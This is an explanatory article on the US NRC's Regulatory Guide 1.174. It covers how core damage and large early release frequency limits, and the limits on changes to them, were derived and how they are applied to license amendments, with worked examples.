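# Combined absolute and incremental risk acceptance guidelines in US nuclear licensing: Regulatory Guide 1.174

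## Background: reactor licenses, risk models and two accident frequencies

In Regulatory Guide 1.174, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear reactors, explains how a plant's operator can use estimates of accident risk to support a request to change the terms of the plant's license. The most important risk figures are the plant's total risk of a serious accident and the increase that the proposed change would cause. The total matters more when the increase is larger. The current text, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), applies to light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant and make up the entire US commercial fleet today.

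### What a license covers, and when it has to change

The licensing basis of a US reactor is the set of rules, commitments and safety analyses under which the NRC lets that particular plant operate. It includes federal regulations, conditions attached to the license, the operator's commitments to the agency, and a final safety analysis report that describes the plant and analyzes the accidents it must withstand. It also includes the technical specifications, which are detailed operating limits such as how often the crew must test a pump and how long a broken one may stay out of service before the reactor has to shut down.

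Operators can make many changes without the NRC's approval. The Atomic Energy Act requires a license amendment (a change to the license that the NRC must approve before it takes effect) only for significant changes, and the NRC has wide discretion over what counts as significant. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, an NRC draft rule from July 2026, describes how the agency defined that threshold in 10 CFR 50.59. An operator must apply for an amendment if a proposed change meets any of the regulation's criteria, which include more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents and more than a minimal increase in equipment malfunctions. Departing from the calculation methods in the safety analysis report can also require an amendment. When the NRC wrote the present version in 1999, it did not let operators use risk models to apply these criteria;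 the 2026 draft would allow them to. Any change to the technical specifications, however small, needs an amendment.

Regulatory Guide 1.174, by contrast, concerns only changes that need the agency's approval. These are mostly license amendments but include exemptions from a regulation.

Operators request changes to the licensing basis because some requirements are expensive for the safety they add. Engineers wrote much of the licensing basis using the deterministic method, in which they choose a set of accidents and require equipment that can cope with each one with room to spare. The method has served well, but it does not rank requirements by how much safety each one adds. For example, if a plant's technical specifications allow three days to repair an emergency diesel generator and the repair takes four, the operator must shut down a reactor that is otherwise running normally. With a fourteen-day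 limit, the crew could finish the repair while the plant kept selling electricity. Less frequent testing saves labor and wear, and it spares workers some radiation exposure where the equipment is in a radioactive area. The NRC lets operators cite savings in money, staff time and radiation dose as benefits of a change. It also has companion guides for the most common kinds of request, which cover equipment testing, pipe inspection, and the repair times and test intervals in the technical specifications.

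In a 1995 policy statement, the agency committed to wider use of risk models in all regulatory matters, partly to remove unnecessary conservatism. It attached the condition that an operator who uses a risk model to find requirements that are too strict should also use it to find places where requirements are too weak, and propose tightening those.

### One accident sequence, step by step

The risk model is a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which lists the sequences of events that could end in an accident and estimates how often each would occur. A sequence begins with an initiating event that disturbs the plant, followed by the success or failure of each safety system that should respond. Analysts draw the possible sequences as branching paths in an event tree. They get the probability at each branch from a fault tree, which traces a system's failure back to failures of its parts and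 mistakes by its operators.

Loss of outside electricity is a good example. A reactor's chain reaction ends within seconds of a shutdown, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel long afterward, so pumps have to keep water moving over it. If a storm cuts the plant off from the grid, two emergency diesel generators should start. If both fail, the plant still has a pump driven by its own steam, which gives time to restore power. If the pump stops before power returns, the water boils away, the fuel overheats and the core is damaged. What happens next depends on the containment, the thick sealed structure around the reactor. The figures below are invented round numbers for illustration.

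| Step in the sequence | Assumed chance | Frequency of reaching this point, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Storm cuts off the grid | once in 50 years | 2 × 10^-2 |
| Both diesel generators fail | 1 in 1,000 | 2 × 10^-5 |
| Steam-driven pump stops before power returns: core damage | 1 in 20 | 1 × 10^-6 |
| Containment fails before people nearby can leave: large early release | 1 in 20 | 5 × 10^-8 |

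Each row multiplies the frequency above it by the chance of the next failure. The hard part is choosing those chances. Each diesel fails one time in 100, and the table puts the chance of losing both at 1 in 1,000 because a single cause, such as contaminated fuel or a flooded room, can disable both at once. If the failures were independent, the chance would be 1 in 10,000.

The same arithmetic gives the effect of a change. Suppose the operator is allowed the longer repair time, and each diesel is then out of service for an extra nine days a year. On those eighteen days, about 5 percent of the year, a grid failure would leave only one diesel available, and it fails one time in 100. That adds roughly 0.0005 to the chance of having no diesel power, which goes from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000. The frequency of core damage by this sequence rises by 5 × 10^-7 per reactor-year, from 1 × 10^-6 to 1.5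 × 10^-6.

A real PRA does this for a very large number of sequences. The NRC groups their causes into hazards such as equipment faults inside the plant, fires, internal and external floods, earthquakes and high winds. A complete model would cover each hazard at full power, at low power and during shutdown, but many plants' models cover less.

### Core damage frequency and large early release frequency

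The core damage frequency (CDF) is the estimated number of core damage accidents per reactor per year, calculated by adding up the frequencies of all the accident sequences that end in core damage. Core damage does not necessarily harm anyone outside the plant. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half the core melted, but the containment held nearly all of the radioactive material.

The second measure, large early release frequency (LERF), is narrower. It is the estimated yearly frequency of accidents in which a large amount of airborne radioactive material escapes the containment rapidly, with nothing to reduce the release, before emergency measures such as evacuation can take effect. The NRC has in mind accidents where the containment fails soon after molten fuel breaks through the reactor vessel, where the release bypasses the containment, or where the containment has been left unsealed.

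The NRC uses CDF as a stand-in for an individual's risk of dying later from cancer caused by an accident, and LERF as a stand-in for the risk of dying soon after the accident. An operator may in principle estimate these health risks directly, but that takes a further stage of modeling with its own assumptions and uncertainties. US plants generally calculate only CDF and LERF. The changes that a proposal would cause in the two measures are written ΔCDF and ΔLERF (read "delta CDF" and "delta LERF"). The example above had a ΔCDF of 5 × 10^-7.

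"Per reactor-year" means for one reactor over one year. The guideline value for a plant's total CDF is 10^-4 per reactor-year, or a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year. Over 60 years, one reactor at that value would have about a 0.6 percent chance of core damage. The United States has about 95 power reactors. If all of them were at 10^-4, there would be about one core damage accident per century on average, and the chance of at least one in the next 40 years would be a little under a third. The guideline value for total LERF is ten times lower, at 10^-5 per reactor-year. If all 95 reactors were at that value, there would be about one large early release every thousand years on average.

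Accident frequencies have to come from a model because no single plant will run long enough to confirm a frequency of 10^-4 from its own history. Even the whole fleet would need centuries to confirm it with any precision.

### What the guide is in law

The NRC issues regulatory guides to describe methods its staff will accept, but the guides are not requirements. An operator may use a different method if it supports the findings the NRC must make before granting a license or amendment. The staff may not treat a departure from Regulatory Guide 1.174 as a violation unless the guide has become part of that plant's licensing basis.

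An operator can leave risk out of its application. If the request fits positions the staff has already approved, the staff normally judges it on traditional engineering analysis alone. If the request goes further, the staff may ask for risk information, and the operator may decline. According to the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2011), the previous revision of the guide, the staff then approves or rejects the application using the information it has. The guide is therefore voluntary, but an operator who wants something the existing rules do not allow has good reason to follow it. The operator always bears the burden of justifying the analysis. If new information points to an unforeseen hazard, the NRC will request a risk analysis and withhold approval until it has reasonable assurance that the public would remain adequately protected.

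The NRC first issued the guide in July 1998 and revised it in November 2002, May 2011 and January 2018, according to its list *Power Reactors (Division 1)*. In the notice announcing Revision 3, the latest version, NRC (2018) singled out its fuller treatment of defense in depth, the use of successive layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one layer.

Revision 3 appears to be still current in December 2026. It was the newest entry when the agency updated its list in February, and the draft rule of July 2026 cites it as the source for CDF and LERF. The surrounding regulations may well change, because that draft is part of what NRC (2026) called its most comprehensive modernization of reactor licensing in decades. They had probably not changed by late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different, narrower measure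 as the first major change to reactor regulations to become final under the same presidential order.

### Five principles, and a test with two numbers

The NRC expects every change under the guide to satisfy five principles:

1. The change complies with current regulations, unless the operator is explicitly asking for an exemption from one.
2. The change is consistent with defense in depth.
3. The change keeps sufficient safety margins, so that the plant still meets the relevant engineering codes and the acceptance criteria in its safety analyses, or revised criteria that leave enough room for uncertainty.
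4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the intent of the NRC's safety goals, its 1986 policy on how little nuclear plants should add to the public's other risks.
5. The operator monitors the effect of the change by measuring performance.

Core damage frequency (CDF) and large early release frequency (LERF) matter mainly for the fourth of the five principles. Favorable values do not make up for failing to meet another principle, and the NRC staff considers all five together.

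The fourth principle considers both total risk and the size of the increase. A rule that accepted any change leaving total CDF below 10^-4 would allow the largest increases at the safest plants. A plant at 10^-5 could add 8 × 10^-5, multiplying its estimated risk by nine. This would use up nearly all the margin that protected people nearby against errors in the estimate.

A rule could limit only the increase in CDF, accepting anything below 10^-5. A plant with a CDF of 5 × 10^-4, five times the guideline value, could then add another 9 × 10^-6 and pass as easily as the safest plant in the country. It could also propose another increase of the same size the next year, and keep doing so, because the rule would not limit the total.

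A high total accident frequency is a reason to doubt that a plant should take on more risk, and the NRC treats it that way. If there are signs that a plant's CDF may be considerably above 10^-4 per reactor-year, the agency wants the focus to be on finding ways to reduce it, even if the proposed increase is very small. A strict cost-benefit analyst might still ask why the total should matter, since an extra 10^-6 per reactor-year adds about the same expected harm whether a plant starts out safe or risky, provided the accidents are alike.

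The NRC had different reasons for permitting only small increases in risk. Its risk estimates were uncertain, and new safety problems kept emerging in the design, construction and operation of plants despite the industry's long experience. It therefore held that reactors should run at a prudent margin above the legal minimum of "adequate protection", the level of safety that the agency must reasonably assure regardless of cost. As an example of such a margin, it cited the numerical objectives it had derived from its safety goals. The agency acknowledges that it could instead have let operators drop any measure not needed for adequate protection if the measure did little to reduce risk or cost more than its safety benefit justified.

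## How the numerical limits were chosen

The total limits of 10^-4 for CDF and 10^-5 for LERF are based on the safety goals that the NRC adopted in 1986. The agency wanted nuclear plants to add no significant risk to individuals or society, and it expressed this aim in two quantitative health objectives (QHOs). The first covers deaths soon after an accident. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from reactor accidents should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed. The second is that running the plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of fatal cancer that people in the area already face from other causes.

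Neither objective is stated in terms of core damage or containment failure. To use the objectives in judging a license amendment, the NRC needed equivalents expressed in the quantities that operators' risk models calculate.

### From death rates to accident frequencies

*Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White 2024), written for the think tank Nuclear Innovation Alliance, sets out the conversion step by step. It follows a calculation by the NRC staff in Appendix D of the study NUREG-1860. The staff took the yearly risk of accidental death in the United States as 5 × 10^-4, or 1 in 2,000, and the yearly risk of death from cancer as 2 × 10^-3, or 1 in 500. A thousandth of each gives the numerical objectives, 5 × 10^-7 per year for early death and 2 × 10^-6 per year for fatal cancer.

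A nearby person's yearly risk of dying from an accident is the frequency of the accident multiplied by the chance that the person dies if it happens. Dividing the objective by that chance gives the highest frequency that still meets the objective. The staff used a 3 percent chance (3 × 10^-2) of dying soon after a large early release, and a 0.4 percent chance (4 × 10^-3) that someone within 10 miles would eventually die of cancer after a core damage accident.

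| | Early death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from other causes | 5 × 10^-4 | 2 × 10^-3 |
| Health objective (0.1 percent of that) | 5 × 10^-7 | 2 × 10^-6 |
| Chance of death if the accident happens | 3 × 10^-2 | 4 × 10^-3 |
| Highest frequency that meets the objective | LERF of 1.67 × 10^-5 | CDF of 5 × 10^-4 |
| Total limit | LERF of 10^-5 | CDF of 10^-4 |

The staff rounded both results down. On these assumptions, a plant at the LERF limit would use 60 percent of the early-death allowance, and a plant at the CDF limit would use 20 percent of the cancer allowance.

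The staff's assumptions add more margin. For the cancer calculation, the staff assumed that every core damage accident leads to a large release through a failed containment. It also took the chances of cancer death and early death from the risk model of one plant, Surry in Virginia, and picked severe releases to represent all the other releases. The release used for the cancer figure had an estimated frequency of 6.7 × 10^-10 per year and contributed about 0.2 percent of Surry's cancer risk. The release used for the early-death figure contributed 8 percent of the early-death risk. With a frequency-weighted average of the main releases that White lists, the chance of early death falls to about 1.1 × 10^-2, and the objective would allow a LERF of roughly 4 × 10^-5.

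Relying on one plant also creates doubt in the other direction, because Surry's reactors are smaller than many in the US fleet and a larger core holds more radioactive material. White expects that plant-specific data would give each plant its own values.

The death rates are also old. The accident rate dates from the mid-1970s, when motor vehicles accounted for about half of it. By 2022 the accidental death rate had risen to 6.8 × 10^-4, largely because of drug overdoses, which arguably are not accidents to which people are generally exposed. The cancer death rate had fallen to 1.4 × 10^-3. The same calculation with the 2022 rates gives a LERF of 2.3 × 10^-5 and a CDF of 3.5 × 10^-4, so both limits are still conservative.

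Cancer rates differ between groups, and a higher background rate produces a looser objective, so the cautious choice would be the rate of the group with the lowest one. White wrongly defends the old rate of 2 × 10^-3 as conservative because no group exceeds it. The lowest rate in White's data is 9.15 × 10^-4 per year, for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. The corresponding CDF would be 2.3 × 10^-4, which is still more than twice the limit.

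### Which numbers the NRC really calculated

The NRC explained the limits differently when it issued the guide. In the NRC's *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998), the notice announcing the first edition, the agency did not derive the CDF limit from cancer deaths at all. It cited a memorandum of June 1990 in which the Commission, the small group of appointees who head the agency, had endorsed 10^-4 as a benchmark for preventing accidents. (The notice misprints that benchmark as 10^-5. Other NRC papers from 1997 give the right figure.)

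The LERF limit is more closely connected to the health objectives. The staff derived it from NUREG-1150, a 1991 study of accident risks at five US plants, which calculated health risks well below the objectives for all five. They scaled the results up until the risk just met the early-death objective, which is usually the harder of the two to meet. They allowed for shutdown accidents and, in some cases, external hazards, because the study had not analyzed them. For the plants that came closest to the objective, the resulting LERF was 10^-5.

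In *Risk-Based Regulatory Acceptance Criteria for Plant-Specific Application of Safety Goals* (1997), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that reviews safety matters for the Commission, raised the concern that five plants might not represent the whole country. It wanted the NRC to work out the appropriate LERF at each site before choosing a figure. One member, T. S. Kress, argued for deriving the limit directly from the early-death objective and making it strict enough for every existing site. The staff judged that differences between sites were not a large factor and kept a single value. According to the NRC, a study that the committee reported in September 1997 confirmed the staff's judgment.

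The CDF limit was harder to defend as a translation of the health objectives. Industry commenters complained that 10^-4 was much stricter than the objectives required, and by the Surry arithmetic it was five times stricter. The NRC's advisory committee had noted in another report that a supposedly subsidiary limit becomes a fundamental goal in its own right if it is much stricter than the goal it serves.

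The committee recommended making the core damage frequency (CDF) benchmark a fundamental safety goal, to keep a balance between preventing accidents and limiting their consequences. In May 1998 the NRC staff still listed this as a possible change to the policy (NRC 1998). In the meantime, the staff defended the benchmark as an expression of the Commission's interest in preventing core damage. The value 10^-4 is best read as a policy choice about how often the country should tolerate core damage, whether or not anyone outside the plant is hurt. The cancer calculation shows that this choice is compatible with the health objectives.

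### Where the change limits came from

The safety goals were an awkward basis for limits on risk increases. The 1986 policy had ruled out enforcing them plant by plant, and the NRC's 1995 policy statement on risk models had endorsed them for deciding whether to impose new requirements on plants generally. In January 1997 the Commission tentatively agreed that the staff could apply the goals to individual plants. It also agreed to "small" increases in risk "under certain conditions", but said that both terms needed definitions and asked the staff for a "sound rationale".

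In April 1997, the staff replied in the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides, Standard Review Plans and NUREG Document*, acknowledging that it was putting the safety goals to a new use. The Commission's 1990 memorandum had treated them as an answer to "how safe is safe enough" when the agency was considering improvements. The staff was now using them to judge how much safety an operator could give up.

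The health objectives do not determine how large a single increase in risk may be, so the staff took the larger change limits, 10^-5 for ΔCDF and 10^-6 for ΔLERF, from the NRC's regulatory analysis guidelines of November 1995. The NRC uses those guidelines to help decide whether to consider a backfit, a new requirement for a plant that already has its license. If fixing a problem would reduce CDF by less than 10^-5, and the containment is reasonably capable, the NRC does not regard the problem as significant enough to justify a backfit analysis.

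The implied reasoning is that if an improvement is too small for the NRC to demand, the NRC can consider allowing a loss of the same size. This gives the limit a basis in existing practice, but the two cases differ somewhat. The backfit threshold spares the agency from analyzing minor problems, while an operator who wants to relax requirements can submit repeated requests, each up to the full limit.

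In 1995 the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organization, published the nuclear industry's own thresholds in its *PSA Applications Guide*. (Probabilistic safety assessment, or PSA, is another name for PRA.) The NRC, however, said it based its change limits on its own regulatory analysis guidelines.

The smaller change limits, 10^-6 for ΔCDF and 10^-7 for ΔLERF, appeared in the NRC's June 1997 draft of the guide, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (DG-1061). There they separated "very small" increases from those that needed closer technical and management review. The figures were provisional. At an NRC meeting in May 1997, one speaker said the numbers for small increases would be "scrutinized at the next round".

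That round produced the NRC's *Final Regulatory Guidance on Risk-Informed Regulation*, a December 1997 staff paper usually cited as SECY-97-287. The staff called the smaller limits reasonable given typical values of CDF and LERF, the typical frequencies of important accident sequences, the regulatory analysis guidelines, and the margin between typical plants and the health objectives. The staff did not combine these into a calculation.

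The staff's more concrete argument was that PRA models have limited precision. Analysts discard accident sequences below some cutoff frequency to keep the calculation manageable, and they decide how much credit to give operators for restoring failed equipment. The staff pointed out that minor changes in such choices could easily move the result by more than 10^-6, so it regarded 10^-6 as representative of the smallest difference a PRA could resolve.

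The argument is a good reason for the NRC not to spend months reviewing an increase of 10^-7, but it is less useful for drawing a line at exactly 10^-6. If modeling choices can shift the answer by that much, calculated increases of 8 × 10^-7 and 1.5 × 10^-6 might describe the same change in real risk. This matters less when an analyst runs the same model with and without the change, because many errors cancel.

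The NRC staff gave reasons for the approximate size of the change limits and accepted the fractions of the total limits that resulted, 10 percent and 1 percent. The 10 percent is the ratio of a backfit threshold to a benchmark from a different document. The staff remarked that its very small increases were 1 percent of the totals but gave no reason for preferring 1 percent to, say, 2 percent. People sometimes treat these fractions as the principle behind the rule, which the NRC's papers do not support.

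### The dispute over very small increases

Under the June 1997 draft, a plant at or above either total limit could propose only changes that lowered its risk or were "risk neutral". A plant with a CDF of 1.2 × 10^-4 could not normally add even 10^-7, while one with a CDF of 8 × 10^-5 could propose an increase of nearly 10^-5.

The NRC held a three-day workshop on its drafts in August 1997 and received about 40 sets of written comments. Industry commenters objected that 10^-4 was stricter than the health objectives and that many plants would fail the test once they counted every kind of accident. They also argued that the rule could reward operators for knowing less about their plants. For example, an operator that had modeled only equipment faults at full power might find a CDF of 6 × 10^-5. If adding fires, earthquakes and shutdown accidents took the total past 10^-4, the operator would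 lose the right to propose any increase.

The staff itself worried that the draft rule made operators and reviewers devote substantial resources to changes in risk that were too small to estimate meaningfully, even though risk information was meant to focus effort on what mattered most. In SECY-97-287, the staff gave the Commission two options.

One decision was to allow very small increases, below 10^-6 per year for core damage frequency and 10^-7 per year for large early release frequency, without a detailed assessment of the plant's baseline risk. Operators could then remove requirements that had little effect on safety. The analysis would also be simpler, because uncertainty about the plant's total risk, including risk from hazards missing from the model, would have little effect on the decision. The NRC staff acknowledged a drawback, which was that plants already above the limits could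 exceed them further, though only in very small increments.

The second option was to keep the risk-neutral rule, which was meant to stop risk from rising at any plant already above a limit. The staff argued that nobody could tell a neutral change from an extremely small increase, so neither operators nor the NRC could verify that a change met the rule.

The staff recommended the first option with two safeguards. If there were signs that base risk exceeded a limit, the staff would ask the operator to explain in writing why it could not practically achieve the same purpose while reducing risk, if necessary by combining the proposal with other changes. The NRC would also track the cumulative effect of the changes it approved.

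*Proposed Final Regulatory Guide 1.174 and Standard Review Plan Chapter 19* (1997), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards dated one day before the staff's paper, called the allowance for very small increases appropriate and recommended issuing the guide. The Commission agreed in March 1998. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (1998) approved very small increases whatever a plant's base risk, provided that operators tracked the cumulative effect and the staff monitored it. The Commission told the staff to treat the values as "a guideline and not a hard cut-off". It also said that the approach should not be concerned exclusively with when to allow increases, and that reducing risk might be the appropriate goal where risk analysis exposed significant vulnerabilities.

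The NRC's voting record, *Final Regulatory Guidance on Risk-Informed Regulation* (1998), shows that all four commissioners supported the allowance. Two disagreed with the staff on other matters. Both opposed the idea of extra guidelines for risk during shutdown, and one also opposed further study of temporary changes to a plant. The Commission approved the guide for publication on May 20, 1998, according to a second NRC memorandum.

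The compromise kept the limits on total risk but gave operators an exception for very small increases. At a plant with a CDF of 2 × 10^-4, an increase just under 10^-6 raises the estimated risk by only about half a percent. A hundred such increases would add about 10^-4, so the safety of the exception depends on the tracking that the Commission required as a condition. For a very small increase, the NRC looks closely at total risk only if something suggests that the total is too high. Otherwise, the numerical part of the decision depends almost entirely on the size of the increase.

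### From "exceeded" to "consistent with the intent"

The guide's fourth principle, which covers risk, changed along with the rule. The 1997 draft required that increases in risk "and their cumulative effect" be small and not cause "the NRC Safety Goals to be exceeded". By the guide's first revision, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2002), the principle was that increases should be small and "consistent with the intent" of the safety goal policy. The 2018 revision keeps that phrase.

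The draft wording treated the goals as a ceiling, which suited a rule that stopped plants above the total limits from adding any risk. That wording fits poorly with an exception that lets those plants add a little more. An agency would not want to rest its safety policy on the argument that a very small increase does not *cause* a plant to exceed a goal it has already exceeded. The later wording avoids this problem because an increase can be consistent with the intent of a policy even at a plant that misses one of its benchmarks.

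The 2002 revision also made it harder to apply the principle of consistency with the safety goals independently of the numerical guidelines. In a footnote, the NRC stated that a change meeting the guidelines counts as meeting the intent of the safety goal policy. The staff had derived the guidelines from the goals, and an operator could now cite the guidelines to show consistency with the goals. This is convenient for applicants and reviewers, but an error in the original derivation would go unnoticed in every application that relied on it.

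The 2002 revision also moved the wording on cumulative effect from the principle to a list of staff expectations, where the effect of successive changes "should be tracked and considered". The Commission's approval had depended on this safeguard, which became less prominent as a result.

### A margin above a minimum that has no number

The NRC argued in the 1997 draft that only small increases in risk should be permitted, because reactors should run at a prudent margin above the legal minimum of adequate protection. It repeated this argument almost word for word in 2018.

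In April 1997 the NRC staff had given two further reasons for small steps. They leave time to monitor each change and correct mistakes before the next one, and they were prudent until the agency had gained experience with the method. The second was a reason for temporary caution, but the NRC did not relax the policy after two decades of experience.

Adequate protection has no numerical definition, which makes a margin above it harder to assess. The Commission asked its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards how the concept related to the safety goals. The committee argued that a plant that has a license and follows the rules provides adequate protection by definition. Licensed plants differ in risk, so the riskiest of them marks a level of risk that the NRC must regard as adequate. Some plants probably exceed the safety goals, so the level that bounds adequate protection must be a higher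 risk than the goals allow.

The goals are therefore stricter than the legal minimum, as the NRC's argument requires, but the argument does not show how much stricter. The bound depends on which plant is the riskiest, and it would move if that plant closed, even though the law and the danger to the public would be unchanged.

The committee concluded that a plant below the goals has a margin, equal to the gap between its risk and the goals, and that the NRC could use part of that margin to grant relief from requirements. For plants above the goals, the task was to reduce the risk as far as the rules on backfits allowed. Taken strictly, this leaves those plants no margin for an increase in risk. Eight months later, the same committee endorsed very small increases at such plants. The two positions are compatible only if an increase below 10^-6 is too small to count, which is close to what the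 staff had argued when it described the limits of the models.

The prudent-margin argument justifies setting a total limit stricter than the legal minimum and approaching it in small steps, but it does not determine the value of the total limit or the change limit. A total limit of 5 × 10^-5 or 2 × 10^-4 would also have left a margin, as would a change limit of 3 × 10^-6.

The objection that the NRC simply picked convenient powers of ten is largely fair as a description of the drafting. The staff's later calculation produced 1.67 × 10^-5 and 5 × 10^-4, but the guide uses 10^-5 and 10^-4. The smaller change limits were in the draft before the staff published its main arguments for them, and the review left them unaltered.

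The point is weaker as a criticism of the limits, because the estimates they apply to are rough, and more precise limits would have suggested an accuracy that the models lacked. The NRC compares the guidelines with mean values because the Commission intended the safety goals to be compared with means. According to NRC staff, the mean in a typical PRA falls at about the 70th to 80th percentile of the uncertainty range. If a plant's mean CDF is exactly 10^-4, the analysts' own model therefore gives a 20 to 30 percent chance that the true frequency is higher. The uncertainty range covers only the uncertainties included in the calculation.

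The rounding matters most to plants with a CDF between 10^-4 and 5 × 10^-4. By the Surry calculation they satisfy the cancer objective, yet the guide restricts them to very small increases. The NRC told operators of these plants that 10^-4 agreed with earlier Commission guidance, which is an appeal to precedent. A better justification is that preventing core damage is worth a separate limit.

The NRC's guidance on using the limits also made their exact values somewhat less important. In the 1998 notice, the agency warned against interpreting the lines between its categories too prescriptively, and it added graduated shading to the guide's charts to show that its review becomes more intensive as a proposal approaches those lines.

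## Sorting a proposed change into a region

An operator estimates how much a proposed change would raise or lower CDF and LERF, then finds the region each result falls in. The NRC draws the regions on two charts, one for each measure, with the plant's base risk along the bottom and the increase up the side. The sorting rule below comes from Revision 3, the current edition, although the NRC has drafted a Revision 4 to accompany a proposed licensing rule.

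| Class of change | ΔCDF per reactor-year | ΔLERF per reactor-year | Condition on total risk | Result for that measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | Below zero | Below zero | None | Satisfies the risk principle |
| Region III (very small increase) | Less than 10^-6 | Less than 10^-7 | No calculation needed, unless there are signs of a total considerably above the limit | NRC considers the change |
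| Region II (small increase) | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | CDF below 10^-4; LERF below 10^-5 | NRC considers the change only if the total meets the condition |
| Region I | More than 10^-5 | More than 10^-6 | No total is low enough | NRC does not normally consider the change |

A change that clearly lowers CDF satisfies the risk principle for CDF. The operator does not have to calculate the plant's total risk, and can usually justify the change by explaining what drives the risk, without a detailed calculation. If the change raises CDF by less than 10^-6, the NRC will consider it whether or not anyone has calculated total CDF. For an increase between 10^-6 and 10^-5, the operator must reasonably show that total CDF is below 10^-4. Above 10^-5, the NRC would not normally consider the change at any plant, however safe. The LERF test has the same form, with every threshold ten times lower.

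A change must pass both tests. The one practical exception is certain shutdown work done with the containment open, when the LERF guideline makes little sense. The operator may then use a stricter limit on base CDF, such as 10^-5, or propose a substitute for LERF.

"Considers" is weaker than "approves", because the change must still satisfy the other four principles.

### When a very small increase still raises questions

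In Region II, the operator has to show that total risk is low enough, but in Region III, the NRC assumes that it is unless something suggests otherwise.

The NRC gives three examples of such a sign. One is a partial risk study whose result already significantly exceeds the total limit, since adding the missing hazards could only raise it. Another is a potential vulnerability found by a margins analysis, which examines how far beyond its design load a plant could be pushed, for instance by a stronger earthquake, and still withstand it. The third is a worrying operating history. The last two can reveal a risky plant even if its operator has never calculated a full CDF.

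A sign of high risk does not automatically block the change, but before the NRC considers the proposal, the operator may have to show why it should not take steps to reduce the plant's risk. The NRC does not define how far above the limit counts as "considerably" above it. A plant at 1.1 × 10^-4 would probably avoid the extra questions and a plant at 5 × 10^-4 would not, but an operator at 2 × 10^-4 cannot be sure.

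### Four proposals at one plant

Suppose a plant has a CDF of 6 × 10^-5 and a LERF of 4 × 10^-6, both below the total limits, and its operator is considering four changes. The figures are invented, but the second change is the longer diesel repair time from the earlier example.

| Proposal | ΔCDF | ΔLERF | Region for CDF | Region for LERF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install an extra backup pump | −3 × 10^-6 | −1 × 10^-7 | Decrease | Decrease |
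| Allow longer repairs to the diesel generators | 5 × 10^-7 | 2.5 × 10^-8 | III | III |
| Test a group of cooling pumps less often | 4 × 10^-6 | 2 × 10^-7 | II | II |
| Test certain isolation valves less often | 2 × 10^-6 | 2 × 10^-6 | II | I |

The backup pump satisfies the risk principle at once. The NRC would also consider the longer diesel repairs, and the operator would not need to give the plant's total CDF unless there were signs that it was high.

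Less frequent pump testing is a Region II change for both core damage frequency and large early release frequency, so the plant's totals matter. Those totals, 6 × 10^-5 and 4 × 10^-6 per reactor year respectively, are low enough that the NRC would consider the proposal.

The fourth proposal adds half as much to CDF as the third, but it fails because it adds too much to LERF. The valves separate the reactor's high-pressure cooling water from weaker pipes that run outside the containment. If they fail, the water escapes through those pipes, and any radioactive release bypasses the containment. In this example every added core damage accident is also a large early release, so CDF and LERF both rise by 2 × 10^-6. That increase is acceptable for CDF at this plant but is twice the larger change limit for LERF. This puts the proposal in Region I, where it fails even though the plant's total LERF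 would rise only to 6 × 10^-6, well under 10^-5.

The LERF test is harder to pass than the CDF test when more than a tenth of the added core damage accidents would lead to a large early release. This is most likely for changes to the containment or to anything that could bypass it.

A second plant might be identical except that its CDF is 2 × 10^-4. If its operator proposes the same reduction in pump testing, ΔCDF is again 4 × 10^-6, but the total CDF is twice the limit, so the NRC would not consider the change. The increase is about 7 percent of the first plant's CDF and only 2 percent of the second's, so a rule based on proportional increases would have favored the riskier plant. The second operator could shrink the change until it added less than 10^-6, though it would then probably have to explain why it was not reducing risk instead. It could also pair the change with an improvement.

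### Total risk before or after the change

The Region II rule refers to "total CDF", which could mean the plant's CDF before or after the change. If a plant has a CDF of 9.8 × 10^-5 and the change would add 4 × 10^-6, the plant is under the 10^-4 limit before the change but over it afterward, at 1.02 × 10^-4.

The first reading is correct. The NRC plots the increase against "base" CDF or LERF, and it takes base risk from a model of the plant as built and operated. It describes assessing the plant's overall base risk and assessing the effect of the change as separate uses of risk results. For Region II, it asks for an assessment of the base values. It also explicitly uses 10^-4 as a guideline value for base CDF and 10^-5 for base LERF. It never tells the operator to add the increase to the total before making the comparison.

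The NRC wants the base model of the plant "before the change" to include the effects of earlier changes. If the model does not yet include them, the operator must submit the estimated effects of changes it has already sent to the NRC for approval, so that reviewers can take them into account.

The choice of reading affects few plants. A Region II change can add at most 10^-5, so it could take a plant past the limit only to about 1.1 × 10^-4. The plant's new base risk would then exceed the limit, and the operator could normally propose only very small increases. Reviewers would also examine an application from a plant so near the limit more thoroughly. Still, an operator in this position would be wise to report both figures.

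### Why the boundaries are blurred

The NRC describes the lines between regions as "intentionally blurry" to show that it has discretion. The lines are also blurry because risk models have limited precision, so the calculated number alone cannot determine which region a change belongs in.

The NRC asks for more evidence as a result gets closer to a boundary between regions. If an increase is tiny compared with the limit, a simple bounding analysis may be enough, which uses pessimistic assumptions to show that the true figure is no higher than some small value. An increase of 9 × 10^-7 is also in Region III, but it is close to the limit, so the operator should support it with a more detailed analysis, and NRC managers as well as technical reviewers will examine the application more closely. In Region II, the distances from both the total limit and the change limit matter.

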